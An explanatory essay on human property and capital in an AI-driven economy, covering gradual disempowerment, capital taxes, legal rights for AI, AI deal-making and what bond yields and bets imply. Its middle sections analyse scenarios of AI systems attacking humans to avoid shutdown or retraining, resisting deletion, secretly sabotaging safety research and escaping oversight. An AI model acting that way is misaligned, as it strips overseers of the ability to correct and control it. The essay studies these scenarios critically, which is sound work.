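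So index investors will own some of Anthropic within weeks, which is much better than the landlords did with railways, but they won't own much. Vanguard's *Anthropic’s IPO puts index rules in the spotlight* (2026) explains that an index counts only the shares that the public can buy, which Vanguard expected to be 5% to 7% of the total. If the company is worth $1.25 trillion and 6% of its shares are available, it enters the index as a $75 billion company. Funds that follow the Nasdaq-100 hold over $800 billion and are estimated to buy about $6 billion of Anthropic's shares. If the woman had her whole $200,000 in such a fund, about $1,500 of it would be in Anthropic. Earlier investors and employees also received all the growth in the company's value before it listed.

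Small leaks like this add up in a fast-growing economy. Suppose that today's owners begin with all the capital and that it doubles ten times. With each doubling, some of the gain goes to newcomers, who might be founders, new investors or AI systems:

| Share of each gain that newcomers get | Original owners' wealth after ten doublings | Original owners' share of all wealth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,024 times as much | 100% |
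| 10% | 613 times as much | 60% |
| 50% | 58 times as much | 6% |

In the last row, the woman's $200,000 has become about $11.5 million if her fund does as well as the average. She could retire comfortably on that, though her descendants might envy the newcomers. Missing out on the new capital therefore mainly threatens her influence, unless the newcomers also bid up the price of things she needs. The threat would shrink if AI companies went public earlier and sold more of their shares when they did.

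### Keeping the title but losing control

Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of influence *gradual disempowerment*. They describe how people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state without any AI planning to take over. Companies hand decisions to AI because their competitors do, and governments do so because AI is cheaper and more reliable than officials. Elections still take place, and the woman's broker still sends her a statement every quarter, but people's decisions have less and less effect on what happens.

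They distinguish two degrees of this. In *relative disempowerment*, people may be richer than ever while their share of wealth and influence shrinks, as in the table. In *absolute disempowerment*, they struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy is booming, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the woman kept all her shares and her dividends rose fivefold, but food, housing and electricity became ten times as expensive, she could buy half as much of them as before.

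Kulveit and colleagues compare the state in such an economy to a *rentier state*, a country whose government lives on income from a resource such as oil and so depends less on its citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and didn't need workers might likewise stop caring what voters wanted. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison, but goes too far in saying that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Those governments have spent a lot of oil money on their citizens while giving them little say in politics. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and is still one of the world's most democratic countries, which gives some hope to countries that have strong institutions before AI becomes dominant. But Norway's government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and serve in the army.

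*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contains the best reply. It argues that if AI systems earn no wages and own nothing, all the income in an automated economy goes to the owners of capital, who are people. They can have AI invest their money, and the economy will continue to serve human tastes because companies want to sell to people with money. Even if AI systems did earn wages, companies could run more copies until those wages barely covered the cost of computing, and governments could tax whatever was left. The paper also argues that the few dozen people in charge of the leading governments and AI companies probably wouldn't let themselves lose control if truthful AI advisers were warning them about it. It estimates that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI technically aligned, is about a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power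 among a few people.

This is persuasive about humanity as a whole, but it gives little reassurance to the woman, who isn't one of those few dozen people. Even now she barely controls the companies she invests in, because her index fund's manager usually votes on her behalf. She is protected because millions of other people want the same laws enforced and have some power over the government. She would lose that protection if power passed to AI systems or to a hundred billionaires.

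*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) instead criticises gradual disempowerment scenarios for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption. A long halt would give people time to notice what was happening and respond. But they might also get used to relying on AI, and a society that has stopped training accountants and civil servants can't easily replace its AI systems with people.

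Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. If both figures rose steeply but voters could still get taxes on AI companies raised whenever they wanted, human influence would evidently depend less on human work than the theory says.

### Sharing the capital by law

Such taxes would reduce what some owners have without any court needing to cancel anyone's title. A legislature could also dilute shareholders by making companies issue new shares to the public. If a company with 100 shares gave 25 new ones to a public fund, someone with one share would still hold a valid share, but would own 0.8% of the company instead of 1%.

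Alexander thinks governments will quite likely step in like this. Voters may tolerate billionaires while the economy needs entrepreneurs, but be less generous to billionaires who are immortal and don't work. Suppose the economy grows by 30% a year, capital returns 30% a year, and a government takes 5% of everyone's wealth each year. After 20 years, an owner who spent nothing would have about 68 times their starting wealth, but only 36% of their original share of the economy.

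The woman might well gain. If the average adult had $600,000 and the government divided the money equally, she would receive $30,000 in the first year and pay $10,000 on her $200,000. So a law that weakened her claim on the companies could leave her better off than one that protected it strictly. She would also depend more on the government to keep making the payments.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, arrange the main proposals by how much control they give people over the capital itself:

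| Proposal | What citizens get | If the government lost interest in them |
|---|---|---|
| Universal basic income | Regular cash payments | It could stop the payments |
| Sovereign wealth fund | Dividends from shares that the state owns | It could keep the dividends |
| Universal basic capital | Shares of their own | It would have to seize or tax the shares |
| Universal basic capital with "kill switches" | Machines that they can shut down or even destroy | They could switch the machines off |

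The last proposal sounds absurd, and Trammell and Ho admit it would be very dangerous if done badly, but they include it because it would restore something like the right to strike. Workers once won concessions by stopping production, and owners with switches could do the same after AI had replaced the workers. People can have power because they are needed to produce things or because they can destroy them, as Trammell and Patel point out, but an index fund gives her neither kind of power.

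Trammell and Ho think that cash payments might last longer than pessimists expect. Nearly every developed country already supports large groups whose work isn't worth much in the market, especially the elderly. They argue that each rich person pays taxes because the others pay for a legal system that punishes anyone who doesn't, and that this could continue after AGI, though they concede that a shock could upset the arrangement. But workers also pay for pensions because they expect to grow old, and the elderly vote in large numbers. The owners of AI companies might not expect ever to need a basic income, and votes may count for less if the government no longer depends on voters. The token tax paper therefore urges governments to pass taxes on AI before they lose the incentive to do so.

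Governments may find it harder to collect a tax on capital than to agree to share the money. Owners can move capital abroad by making their new investments there. Trammell and Patel imagine an investor with equal amounts in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year, the other country will have twice as much of the investor's capital after about a decade. If it earns 100%, that will take no more than a year. Robot factories might also need no local workers, so they could go almost anywhere. Trammell and Patel conclude that a lasting tax on capital would need a degree of international cooperation that they consider unlikely, though not hopeless. The first countries to tax AI companies heavily will provide early evidence. If the data centres stay and the revenue arrives, the prospects for sharing the gains by law will look much better.

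These proposals all divide capital among people. Mowshowitz expects that if AI systems could own capital too, they would earn the best returns and eventually hold nearly all of it, even if everyone fully respected the woman's property rights.

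## Giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts

Some people would let AI systems own capital because they think it would make human owners safer. An AI with savings and contracts would lose them if the legal system collapsed, so it would have a reason to keep courts and registries working. Patel thinks humanity's stake in the future depends on today's laws surviving, and says they are most likely to survive if obeying them is in the AIs' own interest.

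The law would first have to give AI systems *legal personhood*, the capacity to hold rights and duties, such as the rights to own property, make contracts and sue. This could be the "fictional" personhood of a corporation, which *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) distinguishes from the fuller status of a human being. AI systems now have neither and are software that belongs to a company. When an AI agent orders a furnace, the contract binds the person it acts for.

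### Why both sides attack

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, use game theory to ask what happens when a company builds an AI that is roughly as capable as people but has somewhat different goals. They treat people as one player and AI as the other. Each can attack or leave the other alone. People attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it, and the AI attacks by permanently taking away people's power to stop it. The numbers show how well each side achieves its goals:

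| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | AI 1,000; people 1,000 | AI 5,000; people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0; people 5,000 | AI 3,000; people 3,000 |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 3,000 by staying peaceful and 5,000 by attacking. If people attack, it gets nothing by staying peaceful and 1,000 by attacking. The AI does better by attacking in either case, and people face the same payoffs. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would get 3,000 if both stayed peaceful.

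Salib and Goldstein argue that present law pushes both sides into this trap. The company owns all of the AI's time and earnings, so any work the AI does towards its own goals is a loss to the company. An AI that shares 40% of the company's goals is worth much less than a replacement that shares 80%, and the law lets the company delete the AI at any time. If the AI resists, the police will take the company's side. Threatening the AI with punishment wouldn't deter it, because it already expects to lose everything.

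A law against deleting AI systems might not help much either. In one version of the model, people can't delete the AI but can still make it work for them. The AI gets 1,500 by obeying and people get 3,500, which is enough to keep the peace. But if a successful attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no split of the total satisfies both sides, because the AI needs more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting and people need more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving it alone. The AI would also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that cost them money.

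### How small trades could keep the peace

Humans and AI systems can't rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there might be no court left, or nobody to sue. Salib and Goldstein instead propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that they can make ordinary bargains with humans. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power. Without a court, whoever performs first risks getting nothing back, so neither side trades. If a court will enforce the bargain, each side in the model gets 3 points from each trade, compared with 1 point if they don't trade.

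Each trade earns each side only three points, but trade can continue, whereas an attack ends the game. After 1,667 trades each side has 5,001 points, more than the 5,000 it could get from the most successful attack.

The numbers are only illustrative, and the result depends on how much the AI cares about the future. Salib and Goldstein say that players who value later gains less than immediate ones will generally just need more trades, but this holds only if the value of each trade falls by less than 0.06% from the one before. If it falls by 0.1%, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000 points, which is too little to outweigh an attack. With one trade a day, an AI that valued gains a year from now about 20% less than today's would already be at the limit.

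The model also assumes that an attacker loses whatever it has earned by trading. If it could keep those earnings, trading would be better for the AI than attacking only while it expected at least 1,667 more trades. An AI that expected a newer system to replace it within months might expect fewer.

Trade doesn't remove the danger of a panic, because an AI that thinks people are about to attack still does better by fighting. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while people can still take everything an AI produces, since giving up that advantage would show that people mean to cooperate. But they also expect that people could unite to override the rights if AI systems did something frightening. This may reassure people, but it gives an AI less reason to rely on the rights.

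There is some evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. However, neither group in these studies was rapidly becoming more capable than the other, as AI systems might relative to humans.

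### Power, work and courts

The argument applies only while power is roughly balanced. People can switch off a weak AI, so it poses little threat. A vastly stronger AI could win with almost no losses and might need nothing from people. Between these extremes, war would destroy enough that both sides could do better by making a deal. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that destroys 20% of all resources, with each side having a 50% chance of winning. Each side can then expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any split that gives them more than 40%.

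The same calculation gives people a worse result if the AI has a 95% chance of winning. The AI can then expect 76% from a war and people can expect 4%, so a deal that both prefer to war would leave people with between 4% and 24%. People own nearly everything now, so peace might require them to give up most of it. Even if the 41-year-old borrower survived, she might lose her shares.

People also need something to offer. They could trade away land and machines only until the AI had bought what it wanted, so in the long run Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on human labour. Salib and Goldstein expect that labour could stay valuable even if AI did every job better, because of *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work. An accountant would take an hour and charge $300, so the lawyer saves money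 by hiring the accountant. Likewise, an AI that was short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its computing power for more valuable work.

This fails if the AI is short of something people need to stay alive. An AI short of energy would rather maintain its own servers than feed a technician, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it might then "let humans starve in the dark". Even if energy is plentiful, comparative advantage shows only that some trade is worthwhile, and people's wages could still be too low to live on.

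Finally, each side has to trust the courts. An AI would have to believe that a human judge would order a human company to pay it, even if the ruling was unpopular. American courts enforce contracts for foreign companies and immigrants who can't vote, which is encouraging. But foreigners usually have a government that can complain on their behalf, and an AI may not.

### If people have nothing to sell

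Patel's version of the argument holds even if people stop working. He compares people in an AI economy to pensioners. He estimates that an American with a six-figure salary gives up roughly 20% of it to support old people, most of them strangers. Workers pay because otherwise they would have to become outlaws or leave a country where they are doing well. AI systems might pay taxes to support people for the same reason, though Patel thinks they would leave if the rate were 99% or if the law forbade them to work.

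He adds that people start in a strong bargaining position because they own the chips, factories and power stations. AI systems could build their own economy in a desert, but they would grow faster by leasing what already exists, so those that stayed within the law would outcompete those that left.

This is a good argument about the early years, when AI systems would still need to lease human property. After that, the comparison with pensioners weakens, because AI systems may not have parents they love or an old age to plan for. They might also be able to organise a refusal to pay much more easily than young workers can.

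The missing motive could be the fear of being the next to lose one's property, which Guive Assadi describes in episode 48 of the podcast AXRP. Assadi assumes that people might do no useful work and live entirely on rents and dividends. Assadi says that Alaskans own property worth about $1 trillion, and that the other 49 states have enough votes to amend the Constitution and take it, which would bring in about $3,000 for every other American. The other states hold back because their residents fear being next, and because taking the property would give people less reason to work or invest. Assadi also points to Russia after 1917, where industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks seized the factories and land, although a civil war was also under way.

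Lermen's objection, that AIs might respect one another's property but not people's, also came up in the interview. The host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AI systems could agree to take property only from those who do nothing useful. Assadi answered that this should frighten any AI that expects to become obsolete. A model that does useful work today may have only its savings to offer in ten years, which would put it in the same position as the people it had helped to rob. Even an AI that would never become obsolete might refrain, because weaker AIs could refuse to work for it on the old terms.

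The argument therefore depends on AI systems continuing to change, so that today's best model can expect a better one to overtake it. It would be weaker if owners could upgrade old models indefinitely, or if a strong AI could replace weaker ones with copies of itself. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving AI systems legal ownership of their own weights and computers, and similarly expects them to value the law as protection against each other.

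Governments seem able to take one kind of property without making everyone fear for the rest. In 1933 Congress cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and investors kept buying Treasury bonds. The United States abolished slavery without compensating most slaveholders, and its courts continued to protect land and debts. AI systems might likewise reduce human claims, or abolish one kind of claim, while still respecting one another's property. Assadi's reasoning gives more cause to doubt that people would lose everything at once than to doubt that they would suffer this kind of selective loss.

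Companies would also have little reason to spend billions of dollars training AI systems that keep their own wages, and Filan wondered whether the proposal was really a way to pause AI development. Assadi replied that companies could train AI systems to hand over their wages willingly, or the law could give the maker a share of what they earn. But Filan pointed out that a company that can make an AI hand over its wages can probably also make it respect human property. Assadi answered that the first AI systems may be easy to control but their successors may gradually drift away from human goals, and property rights would need to be in place by then.

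### Losing property lawfully

AI systems with these rights could come to own nearly everything, as Mowshowitz expects. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of *AI Rights for Human Safety*, a co-author replied that people might keep an advantage in some kinds of work, and that work that is hard to automate can take up a growing share of the economy. This addresses wages, but not who will own the capital. An AI that reinvested almost all its income would still accumulate capital faster than people, who have to spend much of their income.

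A smaller share wouldn't necessarily make the woman poorer, so she would have more to fear from what the AI systems bought with their wealth. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AI systems to invest in weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and would require them to report how they use their computing power. They argue that such rules can work only if AI systems own property that a court can take in fines. The fines would have to be large, because a small purchase of influence might do no harm at the time but help an AI escape control later.

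AI systems could also change the law instead of breaking it. If they could vote, they might vote to tax land so heavily that people had to sell. A tax of $100,000 a year on the land under the woman's house would force her out even if no one disputed that she owned it. An AI can copy itself, so if each copy had a vote, people would soon be in a minority. *Debatable AI Persons* warns that even partial rights could let large numbers of AI systems sway elections.

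The usual reply is that a group which taxed people out of their homes would invite a stronger group to do the same to it. A simpler safeguard is to deny AI systems the vote. Salib and Goldstein take no firm position on this, but note that foreign companies keep their property in the United States without voting. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems a right to reproduce. They also oppose giving AI systems broad privacy rights, because people need to know how capable the systems are.

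Withholding the vote from AI systems works only while people control the government. Critics of Patel's essay say that groups that lose their economic power rarely keep their political power for long, citing the European aristocracy. Patel had argued that institutions can adapt to great change, since a government founded in the eighteenth century still governs Apple. But Apple's employees and customers are people, and the government still depends on people for taxes and soldiers. The aristocracy is a slightly more hopeful example than the critics suggest, because some families kept their land long after they lost political control. But they lost that control to other people, who relied on the same land law.

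Rights could also make an eventual war worse. An AI of moderate power might trade peacefully for years, grow rich, and attack once people had no chance of winning. Salib and Goldstein admit this but think the rights would still reduce the overall risk, because conflict is practically certain without them. That certainty comes from the payoffs they chose. If rights halved the chance of a war but raised people's chance of losing it from 50% to 100%, people would be no safer.

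### An off-switch for an AI with rights

Several prominent people oppose rights for AI because they fear a court could stop anyone from switching off a dangerous system. They include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the physicist Max Tegmark, the historian Yuval Harari and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division. Alexander and Simon (2026) replied in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that American law would allow an off-switch even if some future AI systems had the rights of natural persons, including a right to continued existence.

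Their answer depends on the difference between deleting an AI and suspending it. An off-switch can save the system's weights and current state so that someone can restart it later. Courts already weigh one person's rights against another's safety, and they let the state restrict a person's freedom if it follows a fair procedure. Alexander and Simon think that nearly every suspension needed for safety would meet this standard, though permanent deletion might not. They also argue that an AI with rights may cooperate with a shutdown, making it much easier to switch off than one that resists. They don't recommend building such systems, but call their work a plan B in case someone does.

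This convincingly answers the claim that rights would make an off-switch illegal. It is less clear that the switch would work on an AI that had bought computers in several countries. A dangerous AI could also do a lot of damage while a court considered the evidence, so the law would have to allow an emergency suspension with a hearing afterwards. A suspension that never ended would stop an AI from achieving its goals, as deletion would, so an AI that expected one would have the same reason to attack as in Salib and Goldstein's first table.

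### Keeping a promise to an AI

AI companies might want to make deals with AI systems well before any legislature grants them rights. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a scenario in which an AI in 2028 secretly sabotages safety research but is too weak to take over. It can expect a stronger model with different goals to replace it soon. The company could offer to pay it to reveal what it has done and help make later models safe.

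Suppose the offer is $1 million, payable in 2035. Under present law the AI would have almost no way to collect. It isn't a legal person, so it can't be a party to the contract or sue the company for breaking it. The AI's owner, probably the same company, could delete it before 2035, or take the money back after it was paid. The AI might not be able to tell whether the offer was real, since the company controls most of what it sees and may have trained it on invented facts before.

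Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests that the company make the contract with people the AI trusts. The AI names, say, ten people, preferably in several countries. Each signs a contract with the company and agrees to recommend publicly that the AI work for it. In return, the company promises each person $100,000 if the AI keeps its side of the deal and would spend the money acceptably. Each person then promises the AI that they will spend the money as it asks.

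A court would enforce the contracts, because both sides are legal persons and have taken on duties. It wouldn't enforce the ten personal promises, so the AI has to trust the people it chose, but not the company, and it doesn't have to expect a court to take an AI's side. If one of the ten cheats, the AI loses only a tenth of the money. Redwood Research's alternative is a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests, with most of the money held back until people can check whether the AI kept its word.

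Neither scheme fully solves the problem of proof, because a company could fake the contracts or the foundation. An AI that can browse the internet and hold video calls would be harder to fool but also harder to monitor. Some readers of Nardo's proposal worried that it would encourage blackmail or favour whichever AI systems were best at manipulating people. Another objected that a sufficiently advanced AI could always gain more by breaking a deal than by keeping it. Nardo replied that the scheme is meant only for AI systems too weak to take over.

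Until 2035, such an AI would be in much the same position as the woman waiting for her pension. It would get its $1 million only if the company stayed solvent and the courts still enforced contracts from 2028.

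## What lenders and bettors charge for the risk that AI upends repayment

An AI that waits until 2035 for its $1 million might never be paid. Every lender takes the same risk and charges interest partly to cover it. A few people have made loans that are explicitly bets on whether AI will end the world, and economists have searched bond prices for signs of what investors expect from AI.

### Loans that only survivors repay

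Someone who bets that the world will end can't collect if they win, so when the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, Caplan, the optimist, paid first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control has ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

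This is a loan at 5.5% a year above inflation, since money growing at that rate doubles in thirteen years. Caplan called it mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner objected in the comments that it was simply a loan, since the end of the world would presumably cancel his mortgage too. The bet is also weak evidence of what Yudkowsky believed. He said, half joking, that he wanted Caplan to bet on humanity's survival because Caplan always won bets and Yudkowsky always lost them.

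Greg Colbourn made a larger bet of the same kind in 2024. A donor to animal charities sent €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, he owes €20,000, adjusted for inflation, to an organisation that the donor chooses. In 2026 Colbourn took $250 from Caplan and promised $500 plus inflation by 2030. Caplan notes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026) that he will double his money in less than four years this time.

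The donor could have left the €10,000 in shares. At 5% a year above inflation, it would have grown to about €11,960 over the 3.67 years of the bet. If *p* is the chance that Colbourn doesn't pay, for whatever reason, the bet is worth €20,000 × (1 − *p*) on average. The two are equal when

20,000 × (1 − *p*) = 11,960, which gives *p* ≈ 40%.

The donor gains on average if the true chance of extinction before repayment is lower than that. Colbourn put the chance at about 50%, so both sides could expect to gain.

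The break-even chance depends on what else the lender could do with the money:

| Loan | Interest above inflation | Break-even chance if the money could earn 1% elsewhere | Break-even chance if it could earn 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan to Yudkowsky, 2017 to 2030 | 5.5% a year | 43% | 6% |
| The donor and Colbourn, 2024 to the end of 2027 | 20.8% a year | 48% | 40% |

We can therefore learn very little about AI from the first bet unless we know what return Caplan expected elsewhere. Colbourn's bet has a different problem, which is that the end of the world would cancel a bank loan too. Someone who borrowed €10,000 at 10% above inflation would owe about €14,200 at the end of 2027, rather than the €20,000 due under the bet, so the bank loan would be the better deal whatever the borrower thought about AI. Colbourn's income was too irregular for a bank, and he said he mainly wanted to show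 that he took the danger seriously, so part of the 20.8% paid for publicity.

### Trust, collateral and inflation

These lenders also face the risk that the borrower survives but doesn't pay. A reader of Caplan's post suggested that Yudkowsky's reliability as a borrower was linked to his views on AI. It might well be, because someone who expects the world to end by 2030 has little reason to save for a payment due that year. The donor expected to get about 90% of the promised benefit from Colbourn. If Colbourn had a 90% chance of paying if the world survived, the break-even chance of extinction would fall from 40% to 34%.

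Collateral would protect the lender but could defeat the purpose of the loan. If Colbourn had to lock up €20,000 to receive €10,000, he would have less to spend before the end than without the bet. A house would work better because he could keep using it while it secured the debt. But he had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce such an agreement, so the donor relied on his reputation.

Both bets adjust the repayment for consumer prices, because high inflation could otherwise let the pessimist repay almost nothing in real terms. Caplan and Yudkowsky also agreed to find another index if the official one became useless. Their terms pass the debt to Yudkowsky's main heir if the heir inherits more than $200 from him.

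In August 2026, five people made a bet about economic growth rather than extinction. Under *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if inflation-adjusted American GDP per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, by the end of 2033. They staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. The stakes rise with consumer prices, and nobody has put any money aside.

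At these odds, a bettor breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%. But MacAskill's side would win in a world where most people might be much richer and need the money less. If a dollar were worth only half as much to them in that world, the chance would have to be 33% for them to break even. So the odds don't directly show what the bettors believe, even with stakes this large.

### Why interest rates might rise before AI arrives

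Far more money is at stake in the bond market. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected transformative AI would push up real interest rates, whether they thought it would make everyone rich or kill everyone. People who expect to be either rich or dead in ten years have less reason to save now, and when people save less, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract savings.

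Economists summarise this with the formula

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

where *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate of the economy. The term *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, partly from impatience and partly because they might not live to see it. The term *σ* measures how strongly people prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. A high *σ* means that people who expect to be richer later need a lot of interest to persuade them to save now.

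In an online version of the argument, Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. If people expect growth of 2%, the real interest rate is 1% + 2% = 3%. If they are certain that AI will raise growth to 30%, the rate is 31%.

In one example, a person sees a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year. At a real interest rate of zero, borrowing $10 costs this person only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that nobody will be alive to repay the loan. Borrowing stops being attractive only when the rate reaches 100%.

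Some evidence supports both halves of the argument. In four rich countries with inflation-linked bonds, higher real interest rates have tended to come before faster growth, although the data cover only a few decades and the periods overlap. On the risk of death, people in Malawi saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives.

Chow and colleagues modeled the thirty-year real interest rate using forecasts that gave transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. Their model gave a rate of 5.9%, compared with 2.8% if such AI never arrived. The actual American rate at the end of 2022 was 1.6%. They concluded that investors either gave very little weight to transformative AI arriving within ten years or were badly wrong.

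### A bet that pays when money is useless

Critics objected that investors who expected transformative AI would have no way to profit from it. A contract that paid $100 the day after transformative AI arrived would be worthless if everyone was by then either dead or so rich that $100 meant nothing. Nobody would want to hold the contract on the last day before AI arrived, so nobody would buy it the day before that, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier day. An investor who bet on rising interest rates could cash in sooner, but only if enough other people came to expect AI in time. The critics thought tens of millions of people would have to cut their saving before rates moved much, because even billionaires can't spend enough to use up the world's savings.

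Chow and colleagues had considered this risk and argued that the bet fails only if AI destroys humanity almost overnight and investors notice nothing beforehand. They also noted that a person who thinks interest rates are too low can borrow and spend the money now, for example on AI safety research, and gain even if rates never rise.

The second answer is right about the individual borrower, but it doesn't explain how a few such borrowers would move interest rates for everyone. The first answer is more convincing if AI's effects become visible years before money stops being useful. The objection is also weaker if AI brings fast growth and leaves property rights intact, because money would still be useful. But investors who expect that outcome may prefer to buy shares in AI companies rather than bet on interest rates.

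### What bond yields have done since

If the theory is right, good news about AI should raise interest rates, but the evidence so far mostly suggests the opposite. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) studied US government bond yields on and around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. (A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price and receives every payment.) Long-term yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks.

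The fall was concentrated around 17 dates when forecasters on the website Metaculus began to expect general AI sooner. The change over the 15 trading days on either side of a release is unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the number of bonds tested. The results for a window twice as long are less certain.

Read literally, the formula implies that investors responded to progress in AI by expecting slower growth or fewer extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that the average release lowered either expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by 0.098 points. The second figure is twice the first because they set *σ* at 2. Impressive new models seem unlikely to have made investors expect less dramatic change, so other explanations deserve attention.

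Inequality is one reason AI could lower interest rates. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Maresca, 2026) describes a model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that in this kind of model, the gains go to owners of risky assets such as shares, while the people whose saving sets the price of safe bonds expect to have less.

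Another explanation is that AI progress lowers yields by making the government better able to pay its debts. Kung, Lustig and Paron (2026) argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while most spending doesn't. They cite official estimates that if productivity grew 0.1 percentage points a year more slowly for a decade, the American government would lose $572 billion in revenue but save only $43 billion in mandatory spending. The effect on yields would disappear if Congress spent the gains on tax cuts, as it did with the surpluses of the late 1990s.

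Real interest rates have nevertheless risen a lot. The usual measure is the yield on TIPS, American government bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices. Thirty-year TIPS yielded about 2.95% on 24 September, up from 1.6% at the end of 2022 (Kotok 2026, *The Scott Bessent Trade*). Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% in early December (Lange 2026, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*).

News about AI doesn't seem to explain much of the rise in the long-run real interest rate. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, estimate that the rate rose by about one percentage point after 2020, but fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points in the three-day periods around AI releases. They call the overall rise a puzzle. AI could still have contributed in ways their method misses, such as through technology companies' borrowing for data centres,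 which isn't confined to the days when new models come out. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says this borrowing is probably pushing rates up already.

In March, when the thirty-year real interest rate was 2.75%, Halperin said the rate was far too low for investors to be seriously expecting 30% growth soon. But he added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether they expected 5% growth.

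### A bond that matures in 2126

In February 2026 Alphabet, Google's parent company, sold a 100-year bond in pounds sterling. Very little of what a buyer pays for such a bond depends on the distant future, so the sale doesn't show that the buyers expect both the company and the courts to last until 2126.

Take a hundred-year bond that sells at par, meaning for its face value of £100, and pays £6 a year. Its yield is 6%. If yields stay the same, the bond will still be worth £100 after thirty years, because it will still pay £6 a year on £100. That £100 is the value of everything the owner receives after the thirtieth year. To find what it is worth today, we discount it by thirty years of interest:

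100 × 1.06⁻³⁰ ≈ £17.

If a bond sells at par with a yield of *y*, the share of its value that comes from payments after year *T* is (1 + *y*)⁻ᵀ. For this bond, payments after year thirty make up 17% of the value, and payments after year fifty make up about 5%. The final repayment of £100 in 2126 is worth 29 pence today.

A buyer who was certain that Alphabet would stop paying in 2056, and that no court would help, would still receive £6 a year for thirty years. That is a return of about 4.3% a year on the £100, which is poor compared with 6% but not disastrous. The buyer could also sell the bond long before 2056 to someone more optimistic. Alphabet's sale of the bond is therefore reasonable evidence that investors expect it to pay for the next few decades, but almost no evidence about what they expect in 2126.

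### Several risks in one yield

A lender who fears that repayment might end for good can charge for the risk each year. Let *r* be the real return the lender wants, *i* the expected inflation rate, and *h* the *hazard rate*, here the yearly chance that repayment stops and the lender recovers nothing. The lender needs a yield *y* such that

(1 + *y*) × (1 − *h*) = (1 + *r*) × (1 + *i*).

When *r*, *i* and *h* are small, the yield is roughly *r* + *i* + *h*. If the lender expects to recover half the money, the charge for the risk is about half as large.

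On 23 November 2026 the thirty-year American government bond yielded 5.295%, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). Three lenders with quite different expectations could all have accepted that yield:

| What the lender expects | Real return wanted | Inflation | Yearly risk that repayment ends | Yield needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times and a good return | 3% | 2.2% | 0% | 5.3% |
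| Higher inflation | 1% | 4.3% | 0% | 5.3% |
| A possible collapse of repayment | 1% | 2.2% | 2% | 5.3% |

The third lender sees a 45% chance that repayment will end within thirty years, while the first sees none.

Inflation-linked bonds (TIPS) help separate the second lender from the others. On 20 August, Kotok compared a thirty-year nominal yield of 5.26% with a TIPS yield of 3.02%. The difference of 2.24 points is roughly the inflation investors expected, although it also includes a charge for the risk that their forecast is wrong. This suggests that fear of inflation doesn't explain why yields are so high. In *Is It Real?*, Chinn (2026) likewise finds that most of the rise in ten-year yields between February and September was in real rates.

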